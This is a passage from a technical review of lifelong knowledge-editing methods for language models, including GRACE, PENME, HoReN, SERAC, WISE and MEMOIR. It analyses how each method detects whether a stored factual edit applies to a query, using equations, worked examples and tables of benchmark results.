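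The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Rizwan and colleagues checked only whether the right prompt ranked first by distance. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the final answers, which also depend on whether the layer is a good place to insert a new vector. Neither result favours the late layers where later comparisons placed GRACE. Fang and colleagues chose those layers to follow common practice and to have GRACE, WISE and HoReN all edit the same place.

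That choice may have hurt GRACE's performance, but it can't be the main reason GRACE failed. HoReN used the same layers and recognised enough rephrasings to score between 0.81 and 0.93 on the four models in the table, so the information it used was also available to GRACE.

A change of layer or model also changes the length of the vectors, and with it the meaning of a radius. For a key of length $r$ and a query of length $s$ with an angle $\theta$ between them, the distance is given by

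$$d^2 = r^2 + s^2 - 2rs\cos\theta$$

Suppose the query and key vectors both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.85, which is an angle of about 32 degrees. The distance between them is 0.55, well within a radius of 1. If both have length 20 and the angle stays the same, the distance is 11. At that length, the query's direction would have to be within three degrees of the key's to fall within the radius. A difference in length alone can also cause a miss, because a query of length 21.5 that points in the same direction as a key of length 20 is 1.5 away from it.

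The number of dimensions has a similar effect. If each coordinate varies by the same amount, typical distances grow with the square root of the number of coordinates. The keys in T5 had 1,024 coordinates, while the full input to a down-projection in LLaMA-3.1-8B has 14 times as many (14,336), so distances would be about 3.7 times as large. The real factor could be larger or smaller, because coordinates in different models don't vary by the same amount. A published radius that worked for T5 therefore doesn't carry over to LLaMA.

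Differences in length seem to account for a good part of the misses. When Fang and colleagues removed length from the comparison, GRACE's score on LLaMA-3.1-8B rose to between 0.33 and 0.41, and locality stayed at 1.00. The averaged states therefore already contained enough information to recognise a third or more of the rephrasings.

Because GRACE scores almost the same on models from separate training pipelines, Fang and colleagues argue more broadly that the fault must lie in how GRACE compares keys and queries, not in any one model's hidden states. The improvement from removing length is better evidence for this than the similar scores are, because if almost no queries match a key, every model scores near its unedited level, whatever the reason, and those levels are all low under the paper's scoring rule.

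To find the main cause of misses in a particular codebook, an operator can log the nearest key, its distance from the query and its radius for each missed rephrasing. If the nearest key belongs to the right edit, the vectors are good enough for that query and the acceptance rule caused the miss. A wider radius, a gentler splitting rule or a comparison that ignores vector length could recover the query. If the nearest key belongs to a different edit, a wider radius would only apply the wrong edit, so the editor needs to compare different vectors.

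## Changing the matching space so that rephrasings are recognised

An editor can recognise more rephrasings if it changes the vectors it compares or how it compares them. PENME and A-GRACE train a small network that gives each query a new vector, which is meant to be close to the edit's vector when the query rephrases that edit. HoReN compares the directions of the model's own vectors without such training, after moving each query slightly towards the keys it resembles. All three keep GRACE's list of edits and its search for the best-matching key.

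### Training a projection on rephrasings and lookalikes

In PENME, Rizwan and colleagues pass each hidden state through a network called the projector before making any comparisons. The projector has two layers, each as wide as the hidden state, with a simple nonlinear step between them. For Llama-2-7b it has about 34 million parameters, or half a per cent of the model's size, and the model's own weights stay frozen.

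The projector learns from pairs of prompts. Let $h(x)$ be the layer 2 state of an edited prompt $x$, let $g$ be the projector, and let $z$ be another prompt. The distance between the two in the new space is $d = \lVert g(h(x)) - g(h(z)) \rVert$, and the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(x, z) = (1 - t)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,d^2 + t\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\max(0,\, m - d)\big]^2$$

The label $t$ is 0 if $z$ rephrases $x$, and 1 if $z$ is a lookalike prompt or a different edit. For a rephrasing, only the first term counts, and training pulls the two vectors together. For the other pairs, only the second term counts, and training pushes the vectors apart until their distance reaches the margin $m$, beyond which the loss is zero.

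Pairs of different edits matter because a rephrasing can be closer to another edit than to its own. PENME includes such a pair only if the similarity between the two edits exceeds a set threshold. It also pairs edits with the closest rephrasings of other edits.

In the Pittsburgh example, again with invented distances, the rephrasing "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" starts at distance 6 from the edited prompt, and the Portsmouth lookalike starts at distance 4. With a margin of 10, the rephrasing contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6^2 = 18$ to the loss, and the lookalike contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times (10 - 4)^2 = 18$. If training moves the rephrasing to distance 2 and the lookalike to distance 9, their contributions fall to 2 and 0.5, and the rephrasing is now closer to the edited prompt than the lookalike is.

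After training, PENME sets the edit's radius to the distance of the farthest training rephrasing plus an allowance $\tau$. If the training rephrasings end up at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, and $\tau$ is 1, the radius is 2 + 1 = 3. A new rephrasing at 2.6 gets the edit, and a new lookalike at 5 does not. But if training had left one rephrasing at distance 5, the radius would be 6, and the new lookalike would get Pittsburgh's answer.

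On 500 CounterFact records held out from training, the projector reduced the share of cases in which the lookalike was closer than the rephrasing from 46 to 6.4 per cent for T5-small, from 10 to 2.8 per cent for GPT2-XL, and from 11 per cent to zero for Llama-2-7b.

Good results depend on the training settings. In a test on GPT2-XL, raising the margin from 10 to 40 increased paraphrase generalisation from 0.634 to 0.967 and locality from 0.831 to 0.977. Training became unstable when the similarity cut-off for pairs of edits was as high as 0.75, because too few pairs passed it.

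### How PENME does on edits it has not trained on

In their main experiment, Rizwan and colleagues trained the projector on the same edits they later tested. For each of 2,000 CounterFact edits, the training data included four rephrasings, three of them written by ChatGPT, and half of the record's lookalikes. They tested on the remaining rephrasing and the other half of the lookalikes. In a second experiment, which came closer to lifelong editing, they trained a projector on 2,000 other CounterFact records, froze it, and then added the edits one at a time.

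| Model | Dataset | Generalisation, trained on the edits | Generalisation, frozen | Locality, trained on the edits | Locality, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | CounterFact | 0.906 | 0.818 | 0.869 | 0.871 |
| GPT2-XL | CounterFact | 0.875 | 0.768 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| T5-small | CounterFact | 0.808 | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| Llama-2-7b | zsRE | 0.966 | 0.792 | 0.987 | 0.716 |
| GPT2-XL | zsRE | 0.940 | 0.768 | 0.957 | 0.733 |
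| T5-small | zsRE | 0.913 | 0.550 | 0.941 | 0.615 |

The CounterFact results improve greatly on those of GRACE, which recognised 0.2 per cent of the rephrasings on Llama-2-7b. However, about one lookalike prompt in eight now gets an edit meant for another subject, while GRACE made this mistake on almost none. Freezing the projector lowered generalisation by 5 to 11 points and left locality unchanged. What the projector learned about rephrasing therefore carries over to new facts of the same kind.

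The frozen projector carries over much less well to zsRE, where it triggered an edit on 28 per cent of the unrelated questions for Llama-2-7b. A deployed module that answered more than a quarter of unrelated queries with a stored string would be unusable, although Rizwan and colleagues call this performance robust. A likely cause is that every CounterFact prompt is a short unfinished statement of fact, so the projector had no ordinary questions in its training data and placed some of the zsRE questions among the edits. Adding everyday queries, which are easy to collect, to the training pairs might solve much of the problem.

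Some evidence suggests that the full version of PENME has little effect on performance in ordinary tasks. Edited models kept the same scores on sentiment classification, summarisation and a test of whether one sentence implies another, with one exception. Llama-2-7b's accuracy on the implication test fell from 0.6476 to 0.6428, a net loss of about ten correct answers in 2,000.

### The same idea in code models

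*Model Editing for LLMs4Code* uses almost the same loss for models that write code. Its method, A-GRACE, averages the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens and feeds the average to a two-layer network, which returns a vector of 256 numbers. Everything else works as in GRACE, with a starting radius of 1. The paper tests A-GRACE on two tasks: CNLE, where the model writes code from a short description, and CSNE, where it writes a comment describing a piece of code. The table gives the percentage of outputs that exactly match the wanted text or, for locality, the model's original output.

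| Model | Task | Generalisation: GRACE | Generalisation: A-GRACE | Locality: GRACE | Locality: A-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | CNLE | 0.03 | 64.54 | 92.89 | 37.46 |
| CodeQwen | CNLE | 0.04 | 61.42 | 89.07 | 39.55 |
| StableCode | CNLE | 0.02 | 57.78 | 91.69 | 33.06 |
| CodeLlama | CSNE | 11.46 | 97.05 | 91.85 | 91.15 |
| CodeQwen | CSNE | 19.29 | 93.38 | 86.61 | 86.29 |
| StableCode | CSNE | 1.99 | 85.63 | 83.73 | 83.21 |

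The abstract describes A-GRACE's locality as similar to GRACE's, but this is true only on CSNE. On CNLE, A-GRACE changed the output for well over half of the requests it should have left alone. The introduction also gives A-GRACE's average generalisation on CNLE as 76.63 per cent, but that is the average over both tasks. The CNLE figure is about 61 per cent.

Matching is harder on CNLE than on CSNE. A "rephrasing" in CSNE is the same code with its variables renamed, so the average over some 200 tokens hardly changes. In CNLE, a language model reworded descriptions of about 15 tokens, and the locality test used the five most similar descriptions in a pool of about 105,000. The smaller margin on CNLE, 1.3 compared with 2.5 on CSNE, may have made matching harder still, because training stopped pushing a lookalike away once it was only 0.3 outside the radius. A smaller radius might have restored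 some locality on CNLE, but the researchers kept GRACE's radius throughout.

Neither averaging the states nor the trained network worked alone. For CodeLlama on CNLE, generalisation was 0.03 per cent with averaged states and no trained network, and 0.04 per cent with the trained network applied to the last token's state. The second result would be strong evidence against last-token keys if the researchers had retrained the network on them, but their description doesn't make clear whether they did. They also chose the final version of each network by its performance on the test set, which makes the scores somewhat too favourable.

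A-GRACE did less well in an independent test. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) invented 140 changes to Python functions, such as a new name or an extra argument, and edited three code models to use them. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of five generated programs passed its tests. After single edits, the models solved 62 to 66 per cent of new problems involving a changed function with A-GRACE, and 64 to 69 per cent with GRACE. These results are weak evidence about rephrasing, because a new problem that needs the same function is not a rewording of the edited one, so there is no reason to expect a key to match it.

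After successive edits with GRACE, CodeLlama still solved 92 per cent of the problems that involved no changed function, and DeepSeek-Coder solved 81 per cent. With A-GRACE, neither model solved any of them, and almost none of the programs they wrote compiled. CodeQwen solved 95 per cent with either method. A-GRACE differs from GRACE mainly in how it computes keys, so with CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, nearly every problem probably fell within some key's radius and received a vector trained for other code. Chhetri and colleagues didn't log which edits applied, so their results can't confirm this.

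### HoReN: comparing directions and moving the query

HoReN first scales every key and query to length 1, so the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them and a difference in length cannot cause a miss. Fang and colleagues argue that in the inner vectors of the feed-forward part, direction identifies the fact, while length mostly reflects how strongly a prompt activates the layer.

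The next step borrows from Hopfield networks, a model of memory in which a noisy input drifts towards the stored pattern it most resembles. Let $q$ be the scaled query and $k_1, \dots, k_C$ the scaled keys. HoReN gives each key a weight according to its cosine similarity to the query, averages the keys with those weights, and moves the query a little way towards the average:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad q_{\text{new}} = \text{normalise}\Big(\sum_i p_i k_i\Big), \qquad q \leftarrow \text{normalise}\big((1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\, q_{\text{new}}\big)$$

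Here "normalise" means scaling back to length 1. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour the most similar keys. HoReN uses $\beta = 20$, so a key with a similarity of 0.8 gets about seven times the weight of a key with a similarity of 0.7. HoReN makes the move once, with a damping factor $\gamma$ of 0.1, and only then applies its similarity threshold, which is 0.85 for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

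The effect on a single query is easy to work out. If one key gets nearly all the weight and its similarity to the query is $s$, the similarity after the move is

$$s' = \frac{0.9\,s + 0.1}{\sqrt{0.82 + 0.18\,s}}$$

A rephrasing at 0.82 moves to 0.852 and passes the threshold. One at 0.80 moves to 0.835 and remains a miss.

HoReN moves only the queries and stores each new key as the model produced it. If it stored moved keys, each new key would shift towards the existing ones, and the keys would gradually crowd together.

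### Why repeating the step destroys locality

A standard Hopfield network has no damping, so each update replaces the query with the weighted average of the keys. Fang and colleagues prove that, from any starting query, repeating this update leads to a fixed point that is also a weighted average of keys. A question about the golden boot therefore ends up among the stored edits just as a rephrasing does, even though nothing in the codebook concerns it.

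Damping slows this drift but doesn't stop it. If an unrelated query has a similarity of 0.60 to the nearest key, and that key again gets all the weight, repeating the formula above gives similarities of 0.66, 0.72, 0.77, 0.81, 0.84 and 0.87, so the query passes the threshold at the sixth step. Measured locality on LLaMA-3.1-8B also fell with more steps, from about 0.95 with two to 0.6 with four and 0.07 with eight or more. Generalisation was already at its best between one and four steps, so extra steps brought little benefit.

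A single step is safe for an unrelated query because the damping factor is small. Such a query resembles all keys about equally, so its weights are evenly spread, but HoReN rescales the average to full length. The query therefore still moves a similar distance, towards the middle of all the keys instead of towards one of them. Fang and colleagues aren't quite right to explain the step's safety by saying that this equal resemblance means the update "barely moves" the query.

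Scaling the vectors to length 1 is also essential. With unscaled vectors, the same update reduced locality to between 0.07 and 0.08, even with 100 edits. A query can have a large dot product with a long key vector that points in quite a different direction.

### Which part of HoReN does the work

Fang and colleagues tested the parts in turn with 1,000 zsRE edits on LLaMA-3.1-8B, using averaged token states throughout.

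| Matching rule | Reliability | Paraphrase generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| GRACE with vectors of length 1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

They credit the last gain, 60 points, to the Hopfield step, but the step should be too small to produce it. By the formula above, it has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.82. The step turns the query by at most 6.4 degrees, so even in the most favourable case it could not admit anything below a similarity of 0.79. For the step alone to explain the gain, about 60 per cent of all rephrasings would have to have similarities between 0.79 and 0.85.

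Shrinking radii may also have lowered the middle row's scores. GRACE's splitting rule shrinks radii when neighbouring edits conflict, whereas HoReN never shrinks them. Fang and colleagues state that they held the matching threshold fixed, but they label the middle version a variant of GRACE, so it may have kept the splitting rule. The scores fit this explanation, because the middle version's generalisation fell from 0.41 with 100 edits to 0.33 with 1,000, while HoReN's rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The paper doesn't include the comparison that could settle the question, which would use scaled vectors, a fixed threshold of 0.82 and no Hopfield step. HoReN's overall result doesn't depend on the answer, but an engineer repairing an existing codebook might find that scaling the vectors and dropping the splitting rule are enough.

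Results also depend on which tokens are averaged to form the key, and using the last 50 to 70 per cent of the prompt worked well. With 30 per cent or less, generalisation at 1,000 edits was between 0.47 and 0.67. With 80 per cent or more, generalisation stayed high but locality dropped to between 0.74 and 0.84. Fang and colleagues suggest that locality drops because longer stretches include the openings that many questions share.

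### From 50,000 zsRE edits to harder data

For their largest test, Fang and colleagues drew 50,000 edits from a pool of 75,658 zsRE-style questions and applied them to LLaMA-3.1-8B in one stream. Reliability stayed above 0.99 and paraphrase generalisation above 0.91 throughout. Almost all of the decline was in locality, which fell to 0.89. AlphaEdit and UltraEdit, the compared methods that edit the model's weights, had lost far more locality by 10,000 edits.

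This shows that the codebook can distinguish a very large number of zsRE questions, but the rephrasings and locality questions in zsRE are both easy. HoReN has no published results on CounterFact, where lookalike prompts would be a harder test of its threshold.

On WikiBigEdit, with 500 to 3,000 edits, HoReN's generalisation was 0.75 to 0.77, and its locality, measured on questions that share a subject with the edits, was 0.63 to 0.68. It missed some rephrasings and also applied edits to questions they should not affect. No change of threshold can reduce both kinds of error, so better results on this data require better vectors. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and propose keys built from several tokens or layers.

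On GPT-OSS-20B, HoReN's generalisation on zsRE was 0.69 after 2,000 edits and 0.66 after 10,000, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 for three other models in the same test. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, so its feed-forward part consists of many small networks, only a few of which process each token. The researchers attached the codebook to the attention output instead of the feed-forward part, and they attribute the drop to this change. Locality was still at least 0.98, so a threshold below the 0.80 they used might have recovered some of the missed rephrasings.

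The tests also included edits from UnKE, a benchmark whose answers are whole passages. After 500 edits, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the wanted passage, was 0.380 for the original questions and slightly lower, 0.338, for rephrased ones. The larger difficulty was getting one stored vector to produce several sentences.

### Keys from a separate sentence encoder

INLAY, the method in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, takes the key from a separate model instead of the edited one. This model is a sentence encoder, trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Such encoders learn from large collections of paraphrases before anyone makes an edit, so INLAY starts with much of what PENME's projector has to learn from its own examples.

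A fixed random matrix then shortens the encoder's vectors. The developer, Aditya Pratap Singh, preferred this to a trained projection because retraining would silently invalidate every stored key. PENME has this problem, so an operator who retrains its projector has to recompute the keys from saved prompts or hidden states. INLAY's keys remain valid even if the operator replaces the language model.

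INLAY gave the new answer to 87 to 89 per cent of rephrasings on CounterFact and more than 99 per cent on zsRE, in three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. These scores are close to PENME's, and INLAY needs no training on the edits. However, each test had only one edit in memory, so a rephrasing could never match the wrong edit.

The encoder does worse on other questions about an edited subject. After an edit about Berkner Island's continent, a question about who discovered the island should get its old answer, but its meaning mostly overlaps with that of the edited question. The RippleEdits benchmark includes a score for how well an edited model preserves other facts about the subject. INLAY scored 0.05 with GPT-J, against 0.17 for the unedited model, and 0.17 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.37 unedited. INLAY also checks whether the query concerns the right relation, but in a separate test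 this only reduced wrong matches from 97 to 67 per cent.

HoReN's misfires on WikiBigEdit also involve shared subjects, so this weakness isn't limited to sentence encoders. We can't tell from PENME's results whether training on lookalike prompts would fix it, because CounterFact's lookalikes keep the relation and change the subject, as with Pittsburgh and Portsmouth. The projector was never trained on lookalikes that keep the subject and change the relation.

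### What each method needs before the first edit

GRACE needs only the faulty query and the right answer. Each repair asks for something more.

| Method | Examples for training | Settings to choose in advance |
|---|---|---|
| PENME | Several rephrasings and lookalikes for each edit | Margin, similarity cut-off for pairs of edits, allowance $\tau$ |
| A-GRACE | Thousands of requests, each with a rephrasing and a lookalike | Margin for each dataset |
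| HoReN | None | Similarity threshold and share of tokens for each model |
| INLAY | None beyond a ready-made encoder | Similarity threshold, lead over the runner-up, relation check |

Needing rephrasings is less of an obstacle than when Hartvigsen and colleagues ruled them out, because a language model can now write them. ChatGPT generated most of PENME's rephrasings, and DeepSeek-V2 generated CNLE's. Two of the CNLE researchers checked 100 of CNLE's by hand and found that 95 had the same meaning as the original. Lookalikes are even easier to make. An editor can change the subject's name without knowing the right answer to the new question, since the model should keep the answer it already has.

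Time is the harder constraint for PENME, because retraining the projector for every correction would be too slow for a quick fix. An operator could retrain overnight and use the frozen projector during the day. For an edit made during the day, the fairest estimate of generalisation is the frozen projector's result on CounterFact, 0.818 for Llama-2-7b, rather than the 0.906 for edits the projector had trained on. The radius formula still requires a few rephrasings of each new edit.

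HoReN avoids all of this, but choosing its threshold also takes labelled examples. For a new model, Fang and colleagues recommend starting from the value for its family and, if necessary, trying four values on 30 edits. Thirty edits are enough to reveal a threshold that rejects most rephrasings, but too few to show that misfires are rare. If none of 30 unrelated queries triggers an edit, the true misfire rate could still be almost 10 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range). To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, an operator would need about 300 unrelated queries without a misfire, and could easily take these from ordinary traffic.

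Users' wordings may also be harder to match than those in any of these tests. The rephrasings in zsRE, CounterFact and CNLE are single questions, statements or requests of about the same length as the original. But a user may ask about the prime minister at the end of a long message about something else. HoReN and A-GRACE would then average the question's tokens with the rest of the message, and the resulting vector could lie far from a key made from the question alone.

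## Training a separate component to detect scope

A codebook decides whether a query falls within an edit's scope by measuring the distance between the query's vector and a stored key. The editors in this section either train a component to decide or base the decision on the weights that hold the edits. GRACE inserts the same vector for every query that matches an edit, whereas these editors compute a new result from the query, so two questions about one edit can get different answers. None of them replaces a hidden state with a stored one, although several change hidden states in other ways.

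### SERAC's classifier and second model

SERAC, the earliest of these designs, keeps each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". When its classifier $g$ matches a query $x$ to a stored edit $z_i$, a small second model $h$ reads both and writes the answer. Otherwise the original model $f_0$ answers:

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{if } g(z_{i^*}, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

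Here $i^*$ is the edit that the classifier rates most likely to apply. Because the second model takes both texts as input, it can use the same edit to answer "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", which isn't possible with a single stored vector. Edits can also take forms other than a question and an answer. When Mitchell and colleagues stored the line "Topic: bananas, sentiment: negative", a chatbot's replies changed from professing love for bananas to calling them too sweet.

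Both parts need training before the first edit. The training data consists of example edits, each with in-scope queries, their right answers, and out-of-scope queries. Mitchell and colleagues produced the in-scope queries by back-translation and by rules that turn a fact into a true-or-false question. For hard out-of-scope queries, they picked questions close in meaning to the edit. The classifier minimises

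$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\log g(z, x_{\text{in}}) - \log\big(1 - g(z, x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

and the second model learns separately to give the right answer to $x_{\text{in}}$ when it also reads $z$.

With ten edits to T5-large, SERAC gave the new answer to 98.6 per cent of rephrased zsRE questions and changed 0.9 per cent of unrelated answers. On a harder version with true-or-false and reasoning questions, the figures were 91.3 and 2.8 per cent. Most of the remaining errors came from the classifier, which correctly classified only 85.5 per cent of the hard in-scope questions. The second model answered 98.7 per cent of them correctly when given the right edit. However, it answered only 4 to 12 per cent of out-of-scope questions correctly, so it usually gives a wrong answer when the classifier sends it one by mistake.

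Mitchell and colleagues built two versions of the classifier. One turns the query and the edit into separate vectors and measures the distance between them, much as PENME does. The other, a cross-encoder, processes both texts together and can compare them word by word. In a fact-checking task, 7.4 per cent of out-of-scope answers changed with the cross-encoder, compared with 24.7 per cent with separate vectors. Many of the claims differed only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 deaths, and a single vector for a whole sentence may not preserve this difference. However, a cross-encoder has to process the query again with every stored edit. SERAC was tested with up to 75 edits, where the extra computation is still small.

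### Defer: learning scope from the edits alone

Defer, a simplified version of SERAC that Hartvigsen and colleagues compared with GRACE, has no such training data and learns only from the edits as they arrive. One small network determines whether to use the original model's answer, and a single-layer network supplies the replacement. Wang and colleagues later tested Defer on LLaMA-2-7B with zsRE.

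| Edits | Reliability | Paraphrase generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

The final scores are far below that of the unedited model, which already gave the requested answer to 36 per cent of the questions. Defer must therefore have overridden the model on almost every edited question and given a wrong answer.

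Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) found the opposite failure when they reran Defer in *MEMOIR*. On Mistral-7B with 1,000 edits, Defer scored 0.40 for reliability, 0.39 for generalisation and 1.00 for locality. The unedited model scores 0.39, so Defer was apparently not overriding it at all. In the earlier test on the same model, the three scores were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.67. Defer is evidently very sensitive to its training settings. Wang and colleagues found the original learning rate of 1.0 unstable on these models and lowered it to 0.00007.

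Neither result is evidence against SERAC itself, because SERAC adds each edit to a list and leaves both trained networks unchanged. A thousand edits made one by one therefore produce the same editor as the same thousand made at once. Defer, by contrast, stores its edits in networks that it retrains with every new edit.

### WISE: routing by the size of the change

WISE keeps the edits in a copy of one matrix, the down-projection of a late feed-forward layer (layer 27 in LLaMA-2-7B). Training changes only the copy, called the side memory. When a query arrives, WISE must decide which of the two matrices to use. Let $a(x)$ be the wide inner vector that enters the down-projection, $W$ the original matrix and $W'$ the copy. The routing score is

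$$\Delta(x) = \lVert a(x)\,(W' - W) \rVert_2$$

This score is how far the layer's output would move if the copy replaced the original matrix. Before the first edit, the two matrices are identical, so every query scores zero. Training on an edit changes the copy's output for the inner vector of the edit's query, and the score rises for queries with similar inner vectors.

Ordinary training doesn't keep the score low for everything else. Wang and colleagues therefore pair each edited query $x_e$ with an irrelevant one $x_i$ and add a margin loss:

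$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_a = {} & \max(0,\ \Delta(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0,\ \beta - \Delta(x_e)) \\ & + \max(0,\ \gamma - (\Delta(x_e) - \Delta(x_i)))\end{aligned}$$

With their settings of $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 10$, the irrelevant query should score at most 5 and the edited one at least 20. If they score 8 and 16, the loss is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. The third term adds to the loss unless the edited query scores at least 10 higher than the irrelevant one. Once both targets are met, the gap is at least 15, so this term is zero.

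WISE sets its threshold $\epsilon$ to the lowest score of any edited query so far. A query that scores above $\epsilon$ goes through the side memory, and any other query goes through the original matrix. A rephrasing only has to score higher than the lowest-scoring edit in the sequence, so it is more likely to reach the side memory than if it had to match the score of its own edit. But the threshold can only fall as edits are added. If a new edit lowers it from 21 to 12, an unrelated query that scores 14 switches from the original matrix to the side memory.

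After 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, WISE had a reliability of 0.77, a generalisation of 0.72 and a locality of 1.00. Its generalisation was nine times GRACE's in the same test, but GRACE was more reliable, at 0.93. WISE's margin loss raised locality from 0.72 to 1.00, but lowered reliability from 0.84 to 0.77 and generalisation from 0.79 to 0.72.

Locality is perfect because zsRE's unrelated questions are easy to tell apart from the edits, and nearly all of them scored below 10. An unrelated question worded almost like an edited one would be a harder test, because the score depends only on the inner vector, and similar wording may produce nearly the same vector.

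### What better routing would add to WISE

A large share of WISE's failures are partly wrong answers that are unrelated to scope. Wang and colleagues list cases in which the model gave "Wime Kaurismäki" instead of Aki Kaurismäki, or "Leez Shipbuilding" instead of Lockheed Shipbuilding. Such answers show that the query reached the side memory, which had learned the edit only in part.

Edits interfere with one another when one matrix holds too many of them. WISE splits the edits into groups, trains each group in a random fifth of the copy's entries, and merges the results into one matrix with a method that resolves conflicting changes. A variant, WISE-Retrieve, keeps several side memories and sends each query to the one with the highest score. The router must then select the right memory as well as detect that an edit applies.

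At 3,000 edits, WISE-Retrieve averaged 0.73 over the three measures, compared with 0.71 for the merged version. With perfect routing it would have averaged 0.82. Locality was 1.00 in each case, so the gain from perfect routing comes entirely from reliability and generalisation, which averaged about 0.60 with the real router and 0.73 with a perfect one. Even with perfect routing, the model would answer more than a quarter of the edited and rephrased questions incorrectly.

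The size of the gap fits the router's measured accuracy. It chose the right memory for about 60 per cent of queries. If the rest did no better than the unedited model, the expected score would be

$$0.60 \times 0.725 + 0.40 \times 0.36 \approx 0.58$$

which is close to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that zsRE's questions are so alike that several memories respond strongly to the same one. When they trained each new memory to stay quiet on samples of earlier edits, routing accuracy rose to nearly 88 per cent. This requires the operator to keep old edits for retraining.

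### MEMOIR's activation patterns

MEMOIR also leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains a second one, but it adds the second matrix's output to the original's. The second matrix starts at zero. Each edit uses only some of its columns, and MEMOIR later uses that choice of columns to recognise the edit.

MEMOIR makes the fingerprint by averaging the inner vectors of the prompt's tokens and subtracting the average over 100 irrelevant prompts. It marks the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 entries, then shuffles the marks with a fixed permutation so that edits don't all land on the model's most important columns. The result is a list of ones and zeros called a mask. MEMOIR stores the mask, and training changes only the columns marked with a one.

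For a new query, MEMOIR computes a mask in the same way and finds the stored mask with the greatest overlap. If the shared fraction of marks reaches a fixed threshold, it activates the columns of the matching edit. Otherwise the second matrix contributes nothing. This detector has no trained parts and resembles GRACE's nearest-key search. Unlike GRACE's keys, a mask records which entries are largest but not their values, so the vector's magnitude matters much less. At one bit per entry, a mask takes 1,792 bytes, a sixteenth of the space the full inner vector needs at two bytes per entry.

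The subsets of columns overlap considerably, although Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues describe them as distinct. Two random masks of this size would share about 29 per cent of their selected columns, or about 1,170. After 1,000 edits, the average column has been used in about 286 of them. The threshold must also be well above 0.29, or unrelated queries would match by chance.

Even so, MEMOIR did much better than WISE on LLaMA-3-8B with zsRE.

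| Edits | Editor | Reliability | Paraphrase generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | MEMOIR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | WISE | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 15,000 | MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 15,000 | WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tested the method without the matching step, letting each query activate the columns of its own mask. Reliability stayed at 0.94 because an edited query always reproduces its own mask, but generalisation fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and locality from 1.00 to 0.68. The rejection rule therefore accounts for nearly a third of the locality score. Most rephrasings shared enough columns with their edit to work without matching.

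### Learned thresholds on unfamiliar data

A learned threshold might adapt where a fixed one fails. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECIPE, which learns how similar a query must be to a stored edit for the edit to apply. When a query matches, RECIPE places a short series of vectors in front of it, like an extra piece of prompt. A trained encoder produces these vectors, so an edit takes about 0.01 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for GRACE in tests by Jung and colleagues.

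The same tests compared RECIPE with LightEdit, which Jung and colleagues developed. LightEdit stores facts as text and retrieves the five that best fit a query, so its cross-encoder doesn't have to process the query with every stored edit. The cross-encoder then accepts or rejects each one. LightEdit puts the accepted facts in the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. If the cross-encoder accepts none, the model runs unchanged. The table gives results after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, including those on a third benchmark, RIPE, which tests an edit's effects on related facts.

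| Dataset | RECIPE: generalisation | RECIPE: locality | LightEdit: generalisation | LightEdit: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| CounterFact | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| RIPE | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Jung and colleagues attribute RECIPE's decline to data that differ from its training set. A learned threshold evidently still has trouble with unfamiliar queries, as PENME's frozen projector did. The comparison may favour LightEdit, however, because its cross-encoder was trained on 1,000 examples and the paper doesn't make clear whether each benchmark supplied its own. Without the cross-encoder, LightEdit's locality on zsRE fell from 1.00 to 0.46.

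LightEdit's results also suggest that SERAC's second model has become less necessary. When Mitchell and colleagues put the matched edit in the original T5-large's prompt, the model gave the new answer to only 48.7 per cent of rephrased questions. LightEdit reached 95 per cent in a similar way with LLaMA-3.1-8B, though about five points of this came from its change to the output probabilities.

### EngramEdit's word-sequence triggers

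Some recent language models have a built-in table of vectors for short sequences of tokens. When one of these sequences appears in the text, the model looks up its vector and mixes it into the computation. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) corrects facts by changing these vectors in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in the table. An edit takes effect wherever one of its exact sequences appears, without a classifier or threshold.

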